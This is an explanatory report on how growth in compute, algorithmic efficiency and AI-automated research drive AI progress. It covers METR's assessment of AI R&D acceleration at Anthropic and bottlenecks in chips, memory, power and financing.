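Developers have increased their compute and improved their methods at the same time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute, which combines the two, as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same capability with a sixth of the compute, each FLOP used with that method counts as six.

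Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. A year later, it has four times as much physical compute and methods that are six times as efficient. Its next model uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but matching that model with the old methods would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so effective compute has grown 24-fold. If the developer had kept its physical compute at 10^25 FLOP, effective compute would at first have grown sixfold.

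Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a sixfold gain yields about 56% as much progress as a 24-fold gain (ln 6 / ln 24). The developer with frozen compute would therefore keep a little over half of its former pace, provided that its methods kept improving as fast as before.

The fourfold growth in the example matches the long-run trend in training compute. The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first puts old and new models on one scale. No single benchmark can compare them all, since a test that challenges today's models is impossible for old ones. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then fitted a capability number for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.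 On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The next step was to separate compute from methods, using the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but shared the same methods. They found three suitable families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168. They then calculated b for the other models, and among the most capable ones it rose by 0.297 a year. To produce the same rise without better methods or data, compute would have had to grow by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

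The result depends heavily on k, and twelve models from one company are limited evidence for estimating it. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives an estimated efficiency gain of about fourfold a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives about twentyfold. The full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. When k is low, compute explains less of the observed progress, so the calculation attributes more of it to methods. Ho and colleagues had no explanation for the low slope of LLaMA 3.1 and trusted it less than the others.

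Other ways of estimating progress do not narrow the range much. Epoch AI collected estimates for pretraining that ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess for all training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. A common weakness of these estimates is that they assume all developers have equally good methods at a given date. Correcting for that could make the estimated rate of progress much faster or up to nine times slower.

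### Whether better methods depend on more compute

Multiplying the fourfold growth in compute by the sixfold gain from better methods assumes that the two are independent. Ho and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their equation, which gives a new method the same percentage gain at every scale, but they lacked the data to test it. If some methods work better the more compute a developer has, part of the sixfold gain came from the growth in compute and would disappear if that growth stopped.

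A method can do this by changing the exponent of the scaling law. Suppose that reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.08 with an old method and −0.10 with a new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^1.25. The efficiency gain therefore grows as C^0.25, or about 1.8 times for each tenfold increase in compute. A developer that quadrupled its compute would gain a further 41% in efficiency without any newer method. If it did so in a year when measured efficiency rose sixfold, new methods would account for only a factor of about 4.2.

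A 2024 estimate found that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain piece by piece, by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding estimates from other papers still left the total below 100.

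They then compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) at several scales. Almost all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. The leading design before that was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with scale. The benefit of smaller changes since 2017 hardly grew with scale.

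When Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Hoffmann's rule for balancing model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, the decade of progress might have brought a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give in chips over ten years.

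The measured speed of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. A series of ever-larger modern transformers gains about 63% in efficiency each year relative to LSTMs. The same series shows no yearly progress relative to a slightly simpler transformer, because its efficiency advantage stays at a factor of two.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The largest models in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects to projecting the results across five orders of magnitude of compute. Better tuning of LSTMs at each size might also shrink the gap. The experiments don't cover reinforcement learning, and they account for improvements in data only through estimates from other papers.

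Data may matter a great deal. Patel and Han paired training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, at up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better methods a 3.7-fold gain. Together they improved efficiency about 1.57-fold a year, far below sixfold. Patel and Han say this is partly because some methods help mainly at larger scales, for instance by keeping long training runs stable. Carefully filtered data may offer less advantage in large models, which have room to learn from poorer text too.

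Cunningham and colleagues responded to Gundlach's work in September 2026. They accept that progress has favoured large scales and describe an extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. If T then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000. If capability worked this way, a developer with fixed compute would eventually be unable to improve its models, however good its ideas were.

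Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing, so they had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to those methods, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible but conjectural, because most of that research has not been done. Gundlach's experiments show which past methods benefited from scale, but they cannot rule out undiscovered methods that don't need it.

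### When a developer's compute stops growing

A developer whose compute stops growing would probably keep improving its models, but more slowly. The table shows how long a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take at different rates, using the slope of 0.168 from Ho and colleagues. The actual gain took about two years and five months.

| Physical compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time for the gain |
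|---|---|---|---|
| fourfold | sixfold | 24-fold | 2.0 years |
| no growth | sixfold | sixfold | 3.5 years |
| no growth | threefold, as Cunningham and colleagues assume | threefold | 5.7 years |
| no growth | 1.57-fold, as Patel and Han measured | 1.57-fold | 14 years |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for a frontier developer, since it leaves out reinforcement learning and is based on very small models. The sixfold row is more plausible in the first year than later, because a developer that has just stopped growing still has methods it has not fully used. Recent history also suggests that progress can continue without much larger training runs. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains.

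The developer would later lose whatever part of the efficiency gain came from growth itself. It could also miss new methods because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an idea that is useful only at large scale may seem to help only a little, or even do harm, in a small test. Experiments also need compute, so a fixed budget could slow the search for methods of every kind.

The progress a company could make on a fixed budget would depend on what it was trying to build. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, and they expect progress there to slow if compute growth does. Their method assumes that a given improvement has the same effect at every scale, so some gains attributed to better methods may have depended on compute, or the reverse. Below the frontier, they found that the compute major developers needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro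 score fell 50-fold. A company with a fixed budget could therefore keep making cheaper models of a given ability. Some of that progress may depend on other developers, however, because small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones.

The developer could also let its models work longer on each task. But with a fixed number of chips, doubling the tokens per task halves the number of tasks the developer can run. If each doubling adds about the same amount to the success rate, as in AISI's cyber tests, three of these gains reduce the number of tasks to an eighth.

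## Whether experiments limit how fast AI can improve AI

Researchers develop a new method by thinking of a change, writing the code for it, and running an experiment on chips to see whether it helps. AI systems now do a growing part of the thinking and coding. A developer could therefore end up with far more research labour than it could hire, while its stock of chips takes much longer to grow. If labour multiplied and the number of chips stayed the same, progress might accelerate, or untested ideas might accumulate.

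Experts disagree widely about how much AI could speed up its own improvement. Some expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems find better algorithms, those algorithms make better AI systems, and several years of progress happen in one, without any new chips. Others, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, expect a speed-up that soon meets an obstacle, such as a shortage of compute or the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms.

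*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives arguments for and against the view that compute for experiments limits how fast AI can improve AI. Extra researchers might save compute by designing experiments more carefully, choosing better ones and trying ideas at a small scale first. Sceptics respond that researchers eventually have to test an idea in a large experiment, however much thought went into it.

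### How easily labour can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. A standard formula keeps this number constant:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The exponent r determines the elasticity, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of either limits output even when the other is plentiful. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

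Suppose a developer's research labour grows tenfold while its compute stays fixed, and the two have equal weights. K and L both start at 1, so Y does too. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. More labour shrinks the second term in the denominator towards zero, so output can never pass 2. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)^2, or about 4.3, and it can keep rising without limit as labour grows.

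| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

The debate is usually about whether the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is above or below 1, since only an elasticity below 1 creates a ceiling. This distinction matters less for the next tenfold increase in labour, which would give a 2.7-fold gain at an elasticity of 0.8 and a 3.2-fold gain at 1. The elasticity would have to be much lower, around 0.5 or less, to prevent a large speed-up early on.

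The table is also slightly too favourable to the developer. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a developer with a fixed stock has to take some chips away from experiments to get the extra labour.

### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from how AI companies had spent their money. If chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. The more strongly it responds, the more easily compute must be replacing labour. The elasticity is therefore the slope in this equation:

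ln(research compute per employee) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute)

They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They assumed that AI contributed no research labour during these years, which was close to true for most of the period.

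The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by using much more of it per employee. On these figures, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so abundant AI labour could keep speeding up research without more chips.

Whitfill and Wu then used a different input, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. Researchers who want to know whether a method works in the largest models need experiments near that scale, and these get more expensive as the models grow. If the price of a FLOP halves while the largest training run becomes four times bigger, an experiment at a tenth of that run's size costs twice as much as before. In this alternative model, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense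 in this theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

The two models describe the same history. A FLOP became cheaper relative to a researcher, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because AI models grew faster than compute prices fell. The companies still spent a rising share of their money on compute. They were switching to the cheaper input if compute is priced per FLOP, but paying more for something they could not replace if it is priced per experiment.

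The data cannot establish which description is right, mainly because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research. According to a press report, OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would be unaffected, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates. It could invalidate the lower one, because assuming a fixed ratio of research to training compute means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation for the lower estimate, so its close fit is partly automatic.

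The same problem weakens the main argument for preferring the lower estimate. Whitfill and Wu argue that if raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not change the result, but the adjustment overturned it. This test is less informative because they did not measure research compute separately. Their headcounts also include sales and operations staff as well as researchers, and companies may have bought chips for reasons other than price. With so few observations, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 both remain plausible.

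The difference matters a lot in the long run. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, an explosion could happen only if each improvement made the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

### Feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues built a series of models to find out when AI research would reach what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress gets faster even though the developer adds no people or chips. A large one-off gain in research speed does not count as one. Full automation of research would not guarantee one either, because each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that progress slowed anyway.

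Their basic model has two loops. In one, better algorithms directly affect how much further improvement researchers can make, usually for the worse, since the easy ideas go first. In the other, which they call the core loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements. They measure each link by the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another, and multiply the links along a loop to get its strength. Progress accelerates by itself if

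direct effect of algorithms + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → research) > 1

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% better algorithms directly let researchers add 0.6% more improvement in a given time. Suppose also that 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.5%, and that 1% more capability raises research output by 0.6%. The total effect is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and percentage growth gradually slows. If 1% more capability instead raises research output by 1%, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up.

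The supply of compute for experiments affects how much additional labour adds to research output. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, 1% more labour at first adds 0.5% to output. After labour has grown tenfold with compute fixed, another 1% adds only 0.09% if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, but 0.76% if it is 2. A feedback loop could therefore accelerate for a while and then weaken as compute for experiments becomes scarce relative to labour. Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs that could limit progress in the same way, including human judgement, data, and the inference compute needed to run the AI researchers. The additional income from more capable systems can relieve some of these shortages by paying for more chips.

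They also made a rough estimate of how strong the loop is today, using Epoch AI's capabilities index. Points on this index are much smaller steps than the units in which GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point has to raise the productivity of AI research and development by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. If these gains compound, ten points would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% and four times as productive at 15%. The 9% estimate is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest figure could be higher.

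*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI's contribution to research labour into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. An intelligence explosion needs fast improvement in both.

A company might have 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of another 1,000. If the systems could do every research task but were no more efficient, the company's research capacity could at most double, because the same chips would be spread over more tasks. If instead efficiency rose without limit but AI could still do only half of the tasks, people would have to do the rest. With the elasticity of 0.61 between tasks that Tadepalli assumes, research capacity could then rise at most 5.9-fold. If AI could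 do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold.

Tadepalli estimated capability growth from the length of task that AI systems can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Estimates of efficiency growth came from the literature. The paper converts both into returns, which must exceed 1 for an explosion. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both 95% intervals extend well below 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations that drew on the full range of uncertainty. That share rose from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Much of the uncertainty about an explosion therefore comes from the wide disagreement over the yearly efficiency gain, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold.

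Tadepalli's model gives a 49% chance of an explosion on fixed chips, but it assumes that experiments are no obstacle. It counts only the chips that run AI researchers as compute, and leaves out the compute used for training and experiments. If near-frontier experiments have no substitute, the chance is lower than 49%.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Better evidence would have to come from inside a company. The fullest so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR was not paid, apart from free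 use of Anthropic's models for the work.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and wrote that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers speed up. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it. METR had a colleague review that person's work.

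METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. METR said that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

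METR was even less certain about the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably did more to start it in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, so it helped mostly by making human researchers faster. METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the change.

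Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obstacle that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Readers therefore have to take METR's word on the point that would help most to settle the argument about experiments. The finding also concerns a company that can keep buying chips, so it doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic's supply stopped growing.

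Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes the cause of a speed-up into account. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the doubling plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

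Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when its public risk report described the effect of AI on its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

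### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Effective compute grows through both physical compute and better methods, so if physical compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply the whole increase in pace. With the fourfold yearly growth in compute and sixfold yearly gain in efficiency used earlier, efficiency would have to grow about 2.8 times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra's own range is two to three times.

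Finding better methods takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, output on fixed compute rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold rise in output takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that the true speed-up of labour might now be about tenfold. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

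Self-reports like these deserve some suspicion. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain this spring, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called very unlikely, at least if fourfold means that every employee does four hours of work in each hour.

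Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, estimated the gain from the amount of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers previously spent half their time on code, and AI helped with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8-fold. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce that much code, which leaves researchers much more time for other work. If they are close substitutes, researchers must have moved most of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output.

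The main weakness of Kwa's estimate is that a line of code written by AI may be worth less than one written by a person. AI tends to write longer programs, and people now ask it for software they would not have bothered to write themselves. If AI's code were 1.83 times as long for the same function, the estimate would fall to around twofold. Kwa settled on about 2.5-fold and noted that others at METR disagreed.

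A gain of 2.5- to 2.8-fold is well short of Cotra's tenfold. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since AI improved between the spring and October, and some to Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code. More experiment compute could also fill the gap. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If compute stays on its earlier trend, labour must rise 6.4-fold to make software progress 2.8 times as fast. If compute rises as much as labour, both need to rise only 2.8-fold. The speedup of Anthropic's researchers could therefore be much smaller than Cotra suggests, but only if the company also gave them far more chips for experiments than the earlier trend would have provided.

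### The dispute over compute's share

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have bought more compute for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. More productive researchers have more ideas worth testing, which makes each extra chip more valuable. A company that can buy compute at a constant price should therefore keep buying until its experiment compute has grown in proportion to its effective labour. If both grow by a factor of M, progress grows by M^0.55 × M^0.45 = M. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

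Applying this to METR's estimate attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour (0.55 × 80%), 36% to experiment compute (0.45 × 80%) and 20% to other causes. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli notes that this does not rule out faster growth in compute for research. The interviews also suggest that experiments mattered. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the team was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

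The weak point is the assumption that the price of compute stays constant, as Tadepalli acknowledges. A developer gets extra chips for research by buying them or by diverting them from training and customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. The developer would then expand its experiments less, and more of the credit would go to AI. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to different price rises, assuming that AI makes labour ten times as productive and that each unit of research progress stays equally valuable.

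| When experiment compute doubles, its price rises | Growth in experiment compute | AI's share of the gain from labour and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | 10-fold | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5-fold | 3.1-fold | 72% | 57% |
| twofold | 2.3-fold | 77% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 81% | 64% |
| without limit | none | 100% | 80% |

By this calculation, AI's share of the whole acceleration returns to half if the price of experiment compute rises by about 15% with each doubling. Tadepalli's claim that AI deserves less than half the credit is therefore sensitive to even a modest price rise. The broader claim that compute deserves substantial credit is much more robust, because experiment compute would still account for 16% of the acceleration even if its price rose 2.5-fold with each doubling.

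Tadepalli also considers two other defences of METR's figure. The first is that Anthropic may have been slow to move chips into research. But AI would account for 80% of the gain from labour and compute only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a frontier developer. The second is that labour might matter much more than a weight of 0.55 implies. However, companies spend more on research compute than on research staff, so if spending reflects how much each input contributes, labour's weight should be lower than 0.55. And if labour and compute are complements, as the interviews suggest, compute's share is larger still.

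Published information does not establish how much compute Anthropic added for experiments. You estimates that the company's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million. But steady growth does not explain an acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and a developer needs steadily growing inputs just to maintain its pace. Anthropic has published how it divided its compute at one point in time, but that is not enough to determine whether research compute grew faster than its earlier trend after October 2025.

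Part of the disagreement may be about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI neither the labour nor the chips would have contributed to the speed-up. In that case METR can reasonably credit the whole 80% to AI, and Tadepalli suggests that it may have done so. The 44% measures how much of the speed-up would have remained if AI had arrived but the extra chips had not. Somebody deciding whether to limit research compute needs this second figure, because such a limit is more effective when compute plays a larger role.

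The split between AI labour and compute also affects how to read Anthropic's threshold. If AI labour alone accounts for 44% of a doubling, it raised the pace only about 1.4-fold, well below a factor of two. Whether Anthropic has met its own condition could then depend on whether the extra chips count as "AI automating research" or as "compute".

### Experiments that need less compute

All of these calculations assume that a given amount of compute supports a fixed amount of useful experimentation. AI might increase that amount by choosing experiments better than people do, so that fewer or smaller ones are enough. For example, better choices might let a developer learn twice as much from each chip-hour of experiments.

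In the constant-elasticity formula, such a gain has the same effect as doubling the chips for experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5 and ten times the labour, research output would rise 3.3-fold instead of 1.8-fold, and the ceiling on output would rise from 2-fold to 4-fold. With an elasticity of 2, the improvement is much smaller (5.2-fold instead of 4.3-fold), because labour was already making up for most of the shortage of chips. Better choice of experiments therefore helps most when the elasticity is low, which is when sceptics expect research to stall.

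Whitfill and Wu's bleaker estimate comes from their frontier-experiment model, which includes a multiplier for how well researchers can predict the results of a large run from a small one. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments as it could at full size. Whitfill and Wu treat the multiplier as fixed because they assume that AI is no better than people at such predictions. If the multiplier rises as AI improves, the number of useful experiments can grow without new chips, and research could continue to speed up even if labour and experiments are strict complements.

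How much better-chosen small experiments can speed up AI progress depends on whether they can reveal what matters in large models. Some methods, such as the transformer, show most of their benefit only at scale. If most future progress comes from such methods, choosing small experiments better would save compute in the early rounds of testing, but the final rounds, which need the most compute, would still have to wait for chips.

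## How shortages of computing capacity slow developers

Developers want more chips than manufacturers can make. The world's computing capacity for AI is growing very quickly, but the leading developers have increased their own use even faster, partly by taking a larger share of the total. They can't keep increasing their share for many more years.

### The leading developers' share

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but fewer were running because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The world's stock of computing capacity tripled in 2025. The capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold,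 according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of this capacity five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
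| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, to companies that run freely available models, and to systems that choose which posts and adverts people see.

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI uses this rate to illustrate what happens if the leading companies keep outgrowing everyone else. In its example, two companies use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching about 41% after 2.5 years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI gives as roughly 80%. Seven months later, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world.

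From then on, developers' computing capacity could grow only as fast as the industry's total, so it could keep quadrupling each year only if the whole industry's capacity did too. In 2025 the largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by about 70%, and new capacity grew 2.7-fold, so a dollar bought about 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. If compute per dollar kept rising at that rate, fourfold growth would require 2.5 times as much spending each year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach almost $16 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of what the world economy now produces.

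Epoch AI concludes that growth in the leading developers' compute will slow unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would keep adding chips, and newer chips would be better. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in late 2026 spending on compute was still growing faster than the world's new capacity, at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

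### Chips, memory and packaging

An AI chip has three main parts that are hard to make, and a shortage of any one holds back the finished chip. Logic dies are pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory feed them data, and advanced packaging joins the two with thousands of tiny wires. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced logic dies and also does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

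According to Epoch AI, the four largest US designers of AI chips used more than 90% of both the world's advanced packaging and its high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could therefore get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers, but they were already buying almost all the memory. Making more memory requires new factories, which CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* says cost $15 billion to $20 billion each and typically take several years to start production.

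The scarcest input to AI chips has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the limit. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and says some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Advanced logic may be the next limit, as new AI chips move to the same manufacturing process as other leading products.

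Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Memory makers also supply phones, cars and games consoles, so demand from AI has raised prices for those products too.

### Electricity and finance

Developers can't run chips without a building that has enough power. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, but this is too slow to offset the growth in capacity. If each year's new chips provide 2.5 times as much compute as the previous year's, they need about 1.8 times as much power. A site needs land, permits, electrical equipment and a large grid connection, and few developers have all of these ready.

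Money could also run short. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, and Nvidia's chief executive puts the cost at up to $50 billion. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three cloud companies, called capital the main bottleneck, ahead of compute. This view has some support. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at five of the largest cloud and technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

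Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion after studying how Anthropic's suppliers raised money. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in US computing infrastructure, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent or promised nearly the whole amount.

Most of the financing, $34.5 billion, goes to a company that exists only to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has also promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion lacks this protection and is repaid last, so it pays 8.5%.

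Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1,428 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Anthropic will use them through the cloud company Fluidstack, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Several property developers are building the sites at the same time, which also eases the shortage of power connections.

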